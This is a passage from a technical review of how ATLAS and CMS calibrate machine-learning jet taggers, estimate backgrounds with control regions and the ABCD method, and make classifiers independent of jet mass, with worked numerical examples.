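Top quarks also supply the c-jets. The ATLAS Collaboration uses events in which one W boson decays to a lepton and the other to two quarks, often a charm quark and a strange quark. Such an event has four jets, and the physicists identify the two from the W boson by finding the assignment that best fits the decay of two top quarks. They then fit the mis-tag rate in ranges of jet momentum. The largest uncertainty comes from the simulation of top-quark pairs.

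Light-jets are abundant, but the tagger rejects so many of them that the few it accepts are hard to find among the b-jets and c-jets that also pass. ATLAS therefore measures a slightly different tagger. The physicists select jets produced alongside a Z boson and transform some of the track measurements before giving them to the network. The altered tagger accepts far fewer b-jets and c-jets but about as many light-jets as the original.

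Such a transformation is possible because tracks from a real decay tend to cross the jet's axis in front of the collision point, whereas a badly measured track is about as likely to appear to cross behind that point as in front of it. Reversing the sign of each track's displacement would therefore hide most real decays and leave the mis-measured light-jets looking much as they did. Once the altered tagger has removed most of the b-jets and c-jets, physicists can fit the masses of the decay points in the remaining jets to find how many are light-jets.

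The result is the mis-tag rate of a tagger that no analysis uses, so physicists have to extrapolate from it to the rate of the real tagger. This extrapolation is a leading source of uncertainty in the light-jet measurement. An error in it would also affect the b-jet and c-jet measurements, which both take the light-jet rate as an input. The effect is small for b-jets, where the uncertainty on the light-jet rate contributes at most about 2% to the efficiency.

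The measurements confirm that GN2 is better than its predecessor, DL1d. At the 70% working point in real data from 2015–2018, it rejects c-jets 3.5 times as well and light-jets 1.8 times as well, close to the improvements in simulation. The simulation predicted how the two taggers compare much better than it predicted their absolute error rates.

### When no pure sample exists

Some kinds of jet don't come with an electron and muon that help identify them. In *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025), ATLAS physicists measured how well a network distinguishes jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. They used events with two jets, where nothing else in the event reveals which jet is which. They relied on the fact that the mix of quark jets and gluon jets is different close to the beam direction than at wide angles.

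Two mixtures are enough if the proportions are known. Suppose one sample is 70% quark jets and the other 40%, and that the tagger accepts 41% of the first sample and 32% of the second. Writing $q$ and $g$ for the fractions of quark and gluon jets accepted,

$$0.7q + 0.3g = 0.41, \qquad 0.4q + 0.6g = 0.32$$

which gives $q = 0.5$ and $g = 0.2$. Nobody has labelled a single jet. The calculation does assume that a quark jet in one sample looks to the tagger like a quark jet in the other, and the proportions have to come from somewhere. ATLAS's older method takes them from simulation. A newer one, called jet topics, depends less on how well the simulation models the process, and it reduced the systematic uncertainty by up to 20% in places.

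At a threshold meant to keep half of the quark jets, the scale factors were 0.88–1.30 for quark jets, with uncertainties of 10–70%, and 0.61–1.05 for gluon jets, with uncertainties of 10–95%. This tagger is a transformer, like GN2, but physicists know GN2's efficiency to about 1% in the best conditions. The difference in precision comes mostly from the jets available for the measurement.

When a Higgs boson with very high momentum decays into two bottom quarks, the quarks fly so close together that they form a single wide jet. The CMS Collaboration has taggers for such jets, but their performance is harder to measure because CMS cannot collect a pure sample of the jets. In *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025), CMS therefore measured the taggers on three kinds of stand-in.

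Gluons sometimes split into two bottom quarks. The resulting jets are plentiful, but they tend to contain more extra radiation than Higgs jets. For one measurement, CMS trained a second classifier, a boosted decision tree, to select the gluon jets with the least extra radiation. For another, it selected jets with two clear prongs and a muon inside, since such a muon often comes from the decay of a bottom or charm quark. The third measurement used Z bosons decaying to two bottom quarks. Their jets resemble Higgs jets most closely, but they are rare and the background is huge.

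All three measurements agreed within their uncertainties. They used largely separate sets of jets, so their agreement is some evidence that they are correct, but some of the uncertainties were too large for this to be a demanding test. For example, the Z-boson scale factor for the strictest threshold of one tagger, ParticleNet-MD, had an average statistical uncertainty of 0.35. The decision-tree method also generally gave larger scale factors than the muon method, which CMS attributes partly to the different kinds of jet the two methods select.

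This choice can matter a lot in the muon method. When the physicists varied how clearly two-pronged a jet had to be, the uncertainty in the same ParticleNet-MD scale factor was 0.28 on average. Similar changes to the decision-tree selection contributed only 0.05. CMS combined the available results in a weighted average, arguing that this reduces the bias of each method. That is reasonable if Higgs jets fall between the stand-ins, but otherwise the average could be wrong.

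Improving the tagger makes this problem worse. CMS's newer taggers are better at separating Higgs jets from gluon jets, even when both contain two bottom quarks, so gluon jets are less suitable as stand-ins for Higgs jets.

### Correcting the whole score

A scale factor applies only to one threshold on one score. If analysts want a different threshold, or combine the network's outputs with different weights, someone has to measure new scale factors. The two ATLAS papers on GN2 use slightly different scores, since the 2026 measurement gives tau leptons a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

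In *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025), ATLAS physicists corrected the outputs of DL1r, an older tagger that gives three probabilities for each jet: bottom, charm and light. They shifted the three outputs for each simulated jet so that the overall distribution matched real data, instead of changing how much each jet counted.

Many such shifts would work. Suppose three simulated jets have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three real jets have scores of 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Moving 1 to 1.5, 2 to 2.5 and 4 to 5 makes the distributions match. So does moving 1 to 5, 2 to 2.5 and 4 to 1.5, but that turns the least b-like jet into the most b-like one. The squared distances add up to 1.5 for the sensible choice and 22.5 for the other. ATLAS looks for the map $T$ with the smallest total,

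$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \int \lvert q - T(q)\rvert^2 \, p_{\text{sim}}(q)\, dq$$

among all maps that turn the simulated distribution into the real one. Here $q$ stands for the three outputs on a logarithmic scale, and the map also depends on the jet's momentum. The reason for moving jets as little as possible is that the simulation already contains a great deal of carefully tested physics, which a correction should disturb no more than it has to.

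Three outputs have no simple ordering to follow, as a single output does. But a theorem guarantees that the best map is unique and is the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. The physicists therefore trained neural networks whose structure makes them convex in the classifier's outputs, and used the gradient as the map.

They derived the map from electron–muon events like those in the GN2 measurement, after correcting the other jets using events with a Z boson. In some regions, the simulation predicted more b-jets in the Z-boson events than there were jets of any kind in the data, so no valid correction for the other jets existed. There the team assumed that every jet in the data was a b-jet, which was acceptable because other uncertainties dominate there.

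For jets between 30 and 100 GeV, the average correction was at most 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. It grew to 0.5–0.75 at the lowest and highest momenta. On average the map always lowered the bottom output and raised the other two, so the simulation had made b-jets look too easy to recognise.

After the correction, the simulated efficiencies agreed with data at all four of DL1r's standard thresholds. They also agreed for the selections used in a search for Higgs bosons decaying to charm quarks, which combine the outputs differently. One map thus replaced several sets of scale factors. But these checks used the same kind of top-quark events that were used to derive the map, so they don't show whether it holds for other kinds of events.

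The method takes the proportion of b-jets from simulation, whereas the likelihood fit adjusts that proportion using control regions. The method's overall precision is similar, partly because a smooth map reduces statistical noise, but it is more sensitive to errors in the simulation of top quarks.

### Jets unlike the ones measured

Searches for new particles use scale factors measured in events with one electron, one muon and exactly two jets, though they rarely look at such events themselves. Physicists assume that the ratio of real to simulated efficiency stays the same for jets of the same kind and momentum. They don't need to assume that the efficiency itself is the same everywhere, because the simulation predicts how it varies from one population of jets to another.

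That can still fail because ATLAS's scale factors depend on the kind of jet and its momentum, and average over everything else. Suppose the true scale factor is 1.00 for isolated jets and 0.90 for jets in crowded events, with the same simulated efficiency for both. If 90% of the jets in the calibration sample are isolated, the measured factor is 0.99. For an analysis in which only half the jets are isolated, the correct factor is 0.95. The 4% error is several times the 1% uncertainty of ATLAS's most precise measurements, and nothing in the calibration sample would reveal it.

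Of these measurements, CMS's comparison of stand-ins tests this assumption most directly, with mixed results. The scale factors were compatible, but they shifted in a consistent direction depending on which jets were used. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* suggests making corrections depend on more properties of the jet. This might help the corrections hold more widely, but each added property would require more data.

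The gap is widest in momentum. The measurement of GN2's b-jet efficiency stops at 400 GeV, because top quarks produce few b-jets beyond that. GN2's training jets went up to 6,000 GeV, and searches for heavy particles need the tagger at momenta far above 400 GeV. Training on such jets may make GN2 better at recognising them, but it doesn't show how often GN2 recognises real ones.

There are physical reasons to expect trouble. Performance begins to fall at around 200 GeV, partly because the tracks in a jet get so close together that the detector has difficulty separating them. The distance that particles travel before decaying also changes. Light covers about 0.45 mm in the average lifetime of a particle containing a bottom quark. Such a particle has a mass of about 5.3 GeV, and at energies far above that, relativistic time dilation lengthens its flight in proportion to its energy:

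$$L \approx \frac{E}{5.3\ \text{GeV}} \times 0.45\ \text{mm}$$

The particle travels about 3 cm before decaying at 400 GeV and about 25 cm at 3,000 GeV. The longer distance takes it past the innermost layers of the tracking detector, so its decay products leave no signals in the layers that measure displacement best. Errors in simulating these jets may therefore differ from errors at 100 GeV.

Physicists can extend a scale factor to higher energies by using simulation to estimate how it might change and increasing the uncertainty accordingly. This brings back the reliance on simulation that the measurement was supposed to remove. If the simulated efficiency for very energetic b-jets is 30% but the real one is 24%, a search that requires two tags keeps 5.8% of its signal instead of the expected 9%. If the search finds nothing, physicists might then rule out a particle that it was not sensitive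 enough to exclude.

### A detector that changes

Scale factors also go out of date, because radiation damage and changes in the number of simultaneous collisions alter the tagger's inputs, even though the network stays the same.

CMS therefore measured its boosted-jet scale factors separately for four periods between 2016 and 2018. It split 2016 into two periods because conditions in the tracking detector changed substantially partway through that year. Each period had its own thresholds and its own simulation with matching detector conditions. CMS could then see whether a tagger's scale factor changed between periods.

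Splitting the data makes each measurement less precise. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, which combines data from 2022 and 2023, the statistical uncertainty for jets of 60–140 GeV is between 0.4% and 3.0%, depending on the score. Dividing the data into four equal periods would double this uncertainty. But if the scale factor changes over time, a combined measurement gives only the average. If it was 1.00 in the first half of the data and 0.94 in the second, the average of 0.97 is correct for an analysis that uses all of the data but 0.03 too high for one that uses only the second half.

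Physicists have an advantage here because they usually analyse collisions long after recording them. They can calibrate a tagger with top quarks from the same months as the events they want to study, and repeat the calibration if they discover a problem with the detector. However, if a tagger helps decide during data-taking which collisions to keep, physicists can still measure its efficiency afterwards but cannot recover the events it caused them to discard.

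## Predicting the background from control regions

Physicists use scale factors to estimate what fraction of background events will pass a classifier. To predict how many will pass, they also need the total number of background events. Simulation often gets this number wrong, especially for collisions that produce many jets, so physicists prefer to estimate the background from real collisions. They can't just count the background events that pass, because any signal would be mixed in with them. Instead, they count similar events outside that sample and extrapolate.

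*HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis* (Baak, Besjes and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure and the software that ATLAS uses for it in searches for new particles. The signal region is the selection where analysts expect the signal to stand out, for example events with a classifier score above 0.9. A control region contains mostly background and as little signal as possible, for example events with scores below 0.5. A validation region usually lies between the two. Analysts adjust their background prediction to match the data in the control region. They then compare the adjusted prediction with the data in the validation region, which they did not use in the adjustment, to test whether the prediction holds outside the control region. They look at the signal region only if the prediction and the validation data agree.

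### Transfer factors

Suppose simulation predicts 1,000 background events in the control region and 50 in the signal region, but the analysts count 1,200 in the control region. They scale up the prediction for the signal region accordingly:

$$N_{\text{SR}} = N_{\text{CR}}^{\text{data}} \times \frac{N_{\text{SR}}^{\text{sim}}}{N_{\text{CR}}^{\text{sim}}} = 1{,}200 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000} = 60$$

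Physicists call the ratio, here 0.05, a transfer factor. A count of 1,200 fluctuates by about 35, or 3%, which adds an uncertainty of about 2 events to the prediction.

Any error that changes both simulated numbers by the same factor cancels in their ratio. For instance, if theorists have underestimated how often the background process occurs, both numbers are too low but their ratio is still right. An error in the total number of collisions also cancels, as does an error in the efficiency of finding an electron when both regions require one.

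Errors that affect one region more than the other do not cancel. Suppose the simulation predicts 50 background events in the signal region for every 1,000 in the control region, but the true number is 60. With 1,200 events in the control region, the predicted background is 60 and the true background is 72, and nothing in the control region reveals the mistake. When a classifier's score separates the regions, an error in the simulated shape of the score distribution has this effect.

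Analysts could reduce such errors by moving the control region closer to the signal region, but it would then contain more signal. Baak and colleagues note that control regions often have looser cuts than the signal region, because the extra events reduce the statistical error. This helps as long as the looser cuts don't make the transfer factor much less certain.

*Search for Higgs boson pair production in the bbWW decay channel* (2026) used a network that sorts events into several classes, along with the number of b-tagged jets, to assign each event to a signal or control region. A fit to the data then set the total amounts of the two largest backgrounds. Their distributions still came from simulation, with extra corrections for one of them.

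For some backgrounds, even the simulated ratio is unreliable. One example is jets that the detector software mistakes for tau leptons. *Estimation of backgrounds from jets misidentified as τ-leptons* (2025) describes how ATLAS measures the transfer factors for these jets in data.

### The ABCD method

The most common way to get the ratio from data requires two variables that each separate signal from background and are independent of each other for background events. A cut on each variable divides the events into four regions. Region A, the signal region, contains events that pass both cuts. Events in B pass only the first cut, those in C pass only the second, and those in D fail both.

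Independence means that background events are equally likely to pass the second cut whether or not they passed the first. The ratio of A to B must therefore equal the ratio of C to D:

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} = \frac{N_C}{N_D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_A = \frac{N_B\,N_C}{N_D}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 background events, of which 10% pass the first cut and 5% pass the second. If the variables are independent, 0.5% pass both. The table also shows a case where the variables are slightly correlated and 0.6% pass both.

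| Region | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| A (passes both) | 50 | 60 |
| B (passes first only) | 950 | 940 |
| C (passes second only) | 450 | 440 |
| D (fails both) | 8,550 | 8,560 |
| Prediction for A | 50 | 48.3 |

In the correlated case, the formula predicts about 48 events when there are 60. The correlation coefficient between passing one cut and passing the other is only about 0.015, which few people would notice in a plot. With this much data, the 12 extra events could be mistaken for a statistical fluctuation. With ten times as much, the analysts would predict 483 events and find 600, an excess of about five standard errors with no signal in it.

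Physicists measure the bias with a closure test, in which they apply the formula where they know the true answer, usually in simulation. The closure ratio is

$$R = \frac{N_B\,N_C}{N_A\,N_D}$$

where all four numbers count background events. It is 1 if the method works perfectly and 0.81 in the correlated example. The CMS Collaboration, in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), defines the non-closure as the distance of this ratio from 1, here 19%.

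An ordinary correlation coefficient of zero doesn't guarantee closure, because two variables can still depend on each other non-linearly. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2020) point out in *ABCDisCo* that independence at a single pair of cuts is enough for the formula, but an estimate is more robust if independence holds over a range of cuts.

### Testing the formula on real collisions

In *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025), CMS looked for hypothetical partners of the top quark, using two outputs of a neural network as the variables. They trained the network to keep the outputs nearly independent for background events. To correct for the remaining correlation, they multiplied each prediction by $\kappa = 1/R$, calculated from simulated events. The 60 values of $\kappa$ for different groups of events ranged from 0.875 to 1.887. Where $\kappa$ was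 largest, the uncorrected formula would have predicted only about half of the simulated background.

This correction assumes that the simulation gets the correlation right. The CMS physicists couldn't test that in region A, where there might be signal, so they tested it inside the control regions. They took the events that fail one of the cuts and divided them again at a lower threshold on the same score. This gave them four smaller regions of real data on which to test the corrected formula. They did the same with the other score, and with both at once. They then moved the thresholds step by step towards the real ones, stopping when the expected signal reached 5% of the events in the smaller version of region A.

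The largest disagreements were 3–15%, depending on the type of event, and CMS took these as uncertainties. The disagreement was only 8% in the set of events with the largest $\kappa$, which is good evidence that the simulation models the correlation well. However, these numbers come from events with the fewest jets, and the signal would mostly appear in events with many. With more jets, too few of the steps met the 5% limit, so CMS used the same uncertainty there and added others by varying the simulation. The largest of these was typically 10–20% but reached 96% for one group of events with the most jets.

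### Sidebands in a mass distribution

If a new particle has a definite mass, its decays produce a narrow peak in the distribution of reconstructed mass, while the background usually varies smoothly. Physicists can then fit a smooth curve to the events in the sidebands, the regions on either side of the peak, and use it to estimate the background under the peak.

Suppose there are 1,200 events between 105 and 115 GeV and 800 between 135 and 145 GeV. A straight line through these counts predicts 1,000 background events between 120 and 130 GeV, and an exponential curve predicts 980. The difference of 20 events is smaller than the statistical fluctuation of about 32, but it matters if the expected signal is 50 events. Finer bins can help show which curve is better, though several curves may fit the sidebands equally well and still differ under the peak.

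The CMS Collaboration used this approach to calibrate a tagger in *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (2026). It looked for the peak from Z bosons decaying to two bottom quarks on top of a much larger background of ordinary jets. It described the background with a polynomial, chose the number of terms with a statistical test, and used the sidebands to constrain the coefficients. The resulting scale factors were compatible with 1, with uncertainties of 10–25%.

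A sideband fit fails if the classifier preferentially selects background events with masses near the signal peak, because the remaining background then has a bump there too. Physicists therefore often train classifiers so that their output doesn't depend on mass.

### Learning the background to Higgs boson pairs

The same CMS paper mainly reports a search for pairs of Higgs bosons, each decaying to two bottom quarks. The signal is four b-jets, which ordinary collisions also produce in vast numbers. Even after the basic selection, CMS expected signal to make up only about 0.1% of the events. A classifier could raise that share to a few percent, so the physicists aimed to predict the background to within about 5%. They judged simulation far too inaccurate for that, so they learned the background from data.

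They first grouped the four jets into two Higgs candidates with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, and calculated how far each event lies from where Higgs pairs should appear:

$$R_{\text{HH}} = \sqrt{(m_1 - 125\ \text{GeV})^2 + (m_2 - 120\ \text{GeV})^2}$$

The second number is 120 instead of 125 because the measured energies of low-momentum b-jets are slightly off. The physicists then divided the events by this distance and by the number of b-tagged jets:

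| $R_{\text{HH}}$ | Two b-tags | Three b-tags | Four b-tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–55 GeV (ring) | used to learn the weights | used to estimate the uncertainty | used to learn the weights |
| Below 30 GeV (centre) | reweighted to predict the background | used for a closure test | signal region |

They trained a network on events in the ring to distinguish those with four tags from those with two. As in the reweighting of simulated showers, they turned the network's output into weights that make two-tag events look like four-tag events. They applied these weights to the two-tag events in the centre to predict the four-tag background there. This extends the ABCD method to many variables, since the weights depend on the jets' momenta, the angles between them and other properties. It assumes that the number of tags is largely uncorrelated with the Higgs candidate masses, so that weights learned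 in the ring also work in the centre.

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points give slightly different weights, so CMS averaged the weights from 20 networks. A separate classifier then scored how closely each event resembled a Higgs pair, and the physicists looked for an excess of events at high scores.

For the first closure test, CMS predicted the three-tag events in the centre, where signal should be ten times rarer than in the signal region. CMS then fitted the prediction to the data, allowing its shape to vary within its uncertainties. The two agreed well, with a p-value above 80% in every data-taking period. (The p-value is the probability of a disagreement at least this large arising by chance.) The fit changed the shape slightly, and CMS added that change as a further uncertainty.

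The second test used events with four tags. The physicists drew five new circles in the plane of the two masses, away from the signal region, each with its own ring, and repeated the whole procedure in each. All the p-values were above 5%. Events in these circles look less like signal than events in the real signal region, so the physicists first had to transform the classifier's inputs to get a similar range of scores. The test therefore checks the method on real four-tag events, but not on those in the signal region.

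To find out how much the prediction could vary by chance, CMS split the three-tag events in the ring into ten samples, each about as large as the four-tag sample, and trained a new set of networks on each. At high scores the ten predictions differed by up to 5–6%, and some of the differences had nearly the same shape as a real signal. In the final fit, it let the background vary in these ways, with an uncertainty of around 1% at low scores and up to 5–6% at the highest.

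A second analysis of the same collisions used different networks and somewhat different regions. The first found a signal strength of 0.9, with an uncertainty of about 2.5, and the second found −1.3, with an uncertainty of about 2.8. Both results are compatible with the predicted value of 1 and with no signal. Their agreement makes an error in only one of them less likely, but both analyses apply weights derived from surrounding events to the centre, so they could still share an error in that step. The second analysis also searched for pairs of Z bosons and for a Z with a Higgs, which occur more often than Higgs pairs. It measured strengths of 3.5 and 0.2, respectively, where theory predicts 1 for each. The uncertainties were nearly 2, so this tested the background only weakly.

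### Signal in the control regions

Real signal events can end up in a control region too. They raise the predicted background and hide part of the signal. Let $\delta$ be the ratio of signal to background in each region. Kasieczka and colleagues show that, when these ratios are small in the control regions, the ABCD formula gives approximately

$$N_A^{\text{predicted}} \approx N_A\,(1 + \delta_B + \delta_C - \delta_D)$$

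where $N_A$ is the true background in the signal region. Analysts often check only that the control regions contain little signal compared with background. But the formula implies that the contamination must also be small compared with $\delta_A$, the signal fraction in the signal region.

Suppose region A contains 1,000 background events and 100 signal events. Without contamination, Kasieczka and colleagues put the probability of such an excess arising by chance at 0.0015. If signal adds 4% to region B, the prediction rises to 1,040, the excess shrinks to 60 and the probability rises to 0.03. Adding a 5% uncertainty to cover the contamination raises the probability to 0.16. The added uncertainty protects against a false discovery but makes a real one easier to miss.

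A better solution is to include signal in every region of the fit, as CMS did in its search for top squarks. Simulation then determines how much of the signal falls in each region, so the result holds only for the kind of signal the analysts simulated.

When a classifier learns the background from data, physicists can also add artificial signal to test for bias in the background model. *Search for a new heavy scalar resonance decaying into the Higgs boson* (2026), another CMS search with four b-jets, did this with up to five times the signal that the physicists expected to be able to detect. They concluded that any bias in the background model did not affect the result.

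### When a validation region disagrees

Analysts who find a disagreement can look for its cause and change the method, provided they haven't yet looked at the signal region. If they can't find the cause, they can correct the prediction by the observed difference. In *Search for single production of a vector-like B' quark* (2026), CMS physicists compared the data with the predicted background bin by bin in validation regions and used the differences to correct the prediction.

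More often, analysts keep the prediction and treat the disagreement as an uncertainty. In *Search for emerging jets in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV* (2025), ATLAS found that prediction and data agreed within their errors, but still took the 3% difference in one validation region as an uncertainty. In *Search for nonresonant production of strongly coupled dark matter in proton-proton collisions* (2026), CMS set the uncertainty to the largest deviation in any of three validation regions, which was 5% to 50% depending on the selection. CMS assigned a further 100% uncertainty to one group of events that needed an additional extrapolation.

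Using a validation region to judge the prediction in the signal region is reasonable only if the error in the signal region is no larger, and physicists can't be sure of that from the data. Good agreement can also be weak evidence if there are few events. With 100 events in a validation region, the count fluctuates by about 10%, so a 5% error in the prediction would go unnoticed.

*Search for the low-mass isotropic signature of QCD instantons in pp collisions* (2026), an ATLAS paper, shows how hard this can be to judge. ATLAS looked for instantons, a process that the theory of the strong force predicts but nobody has confirmed. It used the ABCD method with two network scores and split the part of the plane that passes both cuts into four regions according to the expected ratio of signal to background. The ratio was below 0.2% in the control region, 0.2–0.4% in the first validation region,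 0.4–4% in the second and above 4% in the signal region.

The prediction from the control region was off by at most 2.3% in the first validation region, and ATLAS added this as an uncertainty. The signal region contained 32,789 events. From the fit, ATLAS estimated that about 28,800 were background and 3,900 were signal, each with an uncertainty of 1,100, so the excess was 3.5 standard errors. Random fluctuations in the count are only about 180 events, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the background estimate, and more data alone would do little to reduce it.

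Two checks give reason to take the excess seriously. ATLAS repeated the analysis on events with higher total momentum, where the signal should be negligible, and found no excess. Correcting the ABCD prediction with one generator instead of the average of three reduced the original excess only to 3.0 standard errors. However, the ABCD formula's predictions for events from that generator were wrong by up to 20% in the signal region before the fit, and the excess is only about 14% of the background.

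The second validation region did not settle the question, even though it lies closest to the signal region. The data there were systematically above the fitted model, though mostly within its uncertainties. The ATLAS Collaboration suggests that instantons with lower masses than the simulated ones might have ended up in that region, or that the extrapolation from the control region might underestimate the background. If the extrapolation is too low, some or all of the excess in the signal region could be background too.

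## Making a classifier independent of a chosen variable

An ordinary classifier usually spoils a sideband estimate, which relies on the background varying smoothly with mass. If the signal is a particle with a mass of 110 GeV, the background jets that resemble it most are those with masses near 110 GeV, so a well-trained network gives them high scores. The background that survives a cut on the score then peaks where a signal would, an effect physicists call mass sculpting.

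The made-up counts below contain no signal at all.

| Jet mass (GeV) | Background before the cut | After an ordinary classifier | After a mass-independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80 | 14,000 | 140 | 1,120 |
| 80–100 | 12,000 | 360 | 960 |
| 100–120 | 10,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 120–140 | 8,000 | 240 | 640 |
| 140–160 | 6,000 | 60 | 480 |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 |

To estimate the background between 100 and 120 GeV, analysts can average the counts on either side. Before the cut, this gives 10,000, which is correct. After the ordinary classifier is applied, it gives 300, but 800 background events remain, so the analysts would see an excess of more than 20 standard errors. The mass-independent classifier accepts 8% of the background at every mass, so averaging the 960 and 640 events on either side gives 800, which is again correct.

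The mass-independent classifier lets through 2.5 times as much background in total. If both classifiers keep the same fraction of the signal, though, the extra background barely weakens the search, because all of it lies outside the range where the signal would appear. It also makes the sideband estimate more precise. Comparing classifiers by their overall background rejection can therefore overstate what a search loses when physicists make the classifier independent of mass.

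### Changing the training data

A classifier can still depend on a jet's mass when the mass is not one of its inputs. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 11 quantities that describe how energy is spread within a jet, leaving out its mass and momentum. The signal was a simulated 200 GeV particle decaying to two quarks. The masses of the background jets that passed still peaked at the signal's mass, because the inputs together carry information about a jet's mass. One input, for instance, is closely related to the ratio of the jet's mass to its momentum.

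Physicists can instead flatten the mass distribution, a method called planing. They sort the training jets into bins of mass and weight each jet by the inverse of the number in its bin, separately for signal and background, so that mass alone no longer distinguishes the two. The weights are used only in training, and the finished network scores unweighted jets. Chang and colleagues used planing to find out whether a network relied on mass.

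Planing is quick but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will be independent of mass. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, point out that it flattens the mass distribution without making the other inputs independent of mass. If heavy background jets resemble signal more than light ones do in some other respect, the network can still give them higher scores. Planing also has no setting for trading some classification power for more independence.

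Another method is to rotate and rescale the inputs within each narrow range of mass so that the background has the same averages, spreads and linear correlations in every range. Bradshaw and colleagues call this PCA scaling, after principal component analysis, the standard technique that supplies the rotation.

### Moving the threshold with the mass

It is also possible to train a classifier in the usual way and correct its score afterwards. The simplest example uses a quantity called $\tau_{21}$, which measures how much better two axes describe a jet's energy than one axis does. It is small for jets with two clear prongs. For ordinary background jets its average changes roughly in a straight line with

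$$\rho' = \log\frac{m^2}{p_T \times 1\ \text{GeV}}$$

where $m$ is the jet's mass and $p_T$ its momentum transverse to the beam. Physicists measure the slope $M$ of this line and define a "designed decorrelated tagger", or DDT:

$$\tau_{21}^{\text{DDT}} = \tau_{21} - M\rho'$$

A fixed cut on the new quantity is equivalent to a cut on $\tau_{21}$ that varies with the mass. The correction removes only a linear trend, and Bradshaw and colleagues found no such simple relation for jets with three or more prongs. Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017) needed a quadratic correction even for $\tau_{21}$ in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, possibly because they had first trimmed stray energy from their jets.

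A more general correction replaces each score with its rank among background jets of the same mass. Suppose the ordinary classifier in the first table had a threshold of 0.8. At 100–120 GeV, 8% of background jets score higher than that, so a score of 0.8 becomes a rank of 0.92. At 80–100 GeV, only 3% score higher, so the same score becomes 0.97. A cut at a rank of 0.92 keeps 8% of the background at every mass and gives the last column of the table. Jets of the same mass stay in the same order, so the classifier separates them as well as before.

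Correcting a single score is straightforward, but a classifier with several outputs doesn't rank jets in a single order. Physicists can then train a conditional flow, an invertible network that takes the mass as an extra input and transforms the background outputs so that their distribution is the same at every mass. An optimal transport map, like the one ATLAS used to correct the outputs of DL1r, can do the same. All of these corrections require enough background jets at every mass to measure the distribution of scores, including the rare high scores that a tight cut selects.

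The uBoost method changes how boosted decision trees are trained. Each new tree gives more weight to background jets at masses where too few have passed so far, and less weight where too many have. The right weights depend on how tight the cut is, so Bradshaw and colleagues trained 20 sets of trees for different signal efficiencies.

They measured what each method cost in AUC, the probability of ranking a signal jet above a background jet:

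| Classifier and method | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PCA scaling | 0.872 | 0.829 |
| Neural network, planing | 0.872 | 0.778 |
| Boosted decision tree, uBoost | 0.863 | 0.783 |
| $\tau_{21}$ alone, DDT | 0.747 | 0.687 |

At a signal efficiency of 50%, the planed network let through nearly three times as much background as the original. All four methods greatly reduced the sculpting, but by different amounts, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a network can lose much of its advantage and still outperform a single hand-made quantity, since the planed network had a higher AUC than uncorrected $\tau_{21}$.

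### Training against a second network

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer proposed in 2016 to train a classifier together with a second network, the adversary, which predicts the unwanted variable from the classifier's score. Shimmin and colleagues applied this to jet mass. The classifier's training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

while the adversary's training minimises $L_{\text{adversary}}$, its own prediction error. If the score reveals the mass, the adversary's error is small and the classifier's loss goes up. The constant $\lambda$, here 100, sets how much this matters compared with classifying jets correctly.

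The classifier had 11 inputs, including the jet mass. The adversary received only the classifier's score and predicted which of ten mass ranges a background jet belonged to. Each range held a tenth of the background, so if the score were unrelated to mass, the adversary would be right only one time in ten. Signal jets didn't count towards the adversary's error. The physicists trained the adversary for 100 steps before they began to update the classifier, and gave the adversary a much higher learning rate so that it could adapt as the scores changed.

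They then simulated a search for a 100 GeV particle, with 100 signal and 1,000 background events, and determined the signal's expected significance from a fit to the mass distribution. The table gives this significance, in standard errors, at the best threshold for each classifier.

| Uncertainty on the amount of background | Ordinary network | Adversarial network | $\tau_{21}$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
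| 5% | 4.97 | 5.05 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 2.82 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

When the background was well known, the two networks did about equally well. With a 50% uncertainty in the background, the ordinary network did best with a threshold that accepted every event. Any stricter threshold made the search worse, because the remaining background looked too much like signal for the fit to tell them apart. The adversarial network did best with a loose threshold that kept 82% of the signal and 48% of the background.

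The simplified test assumes that only the total amount of background is uncertain and that the simulation gets the background's shape right. Shimmin and colleagues think this probably understates the effect of realistic uncertainties. They also found that the adversarial network still distorted the mass distribution considerably when they tightened the cut to keep 50% of the signal. The network's average score barely depended on mass, but the spread of its scores still varied with mass.

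Adversarial training is difficult to get right. Ordinary training minimizes a loss function, but in adversarial training one network is trained to lower part of the loss while the other is trained to raise it. Kasieczka and Shih report that without careful tuning the training can diverge to a meaningless result, and that adding an adversary more than doubled the number of settings they had to choose.

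CMS nevertheless used an adversary for DeepAK8-MD, one of its taggers for wide jets from Higgs and other heavy particles. CMS physicists used a simpler method for a newer tagger, which recognises Higgs bosons decaying to two W bosons. They trained it on simulated particles of many different masses, so that no particular mass indicated signal (*Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, 2026).

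They compared the two taggers by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much a cut changes the background's mass distribution. The divergence is 0 if the distributions before and after the cut have the same shape and 1 if they don't overlap. It is about 0.10 for the ordinary classifier in the first table. The new tagger had consistently lower values than DeepAK8-MD, though there was some evidence of a mismatch at the lowest and highest masses.

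### Distance correlation

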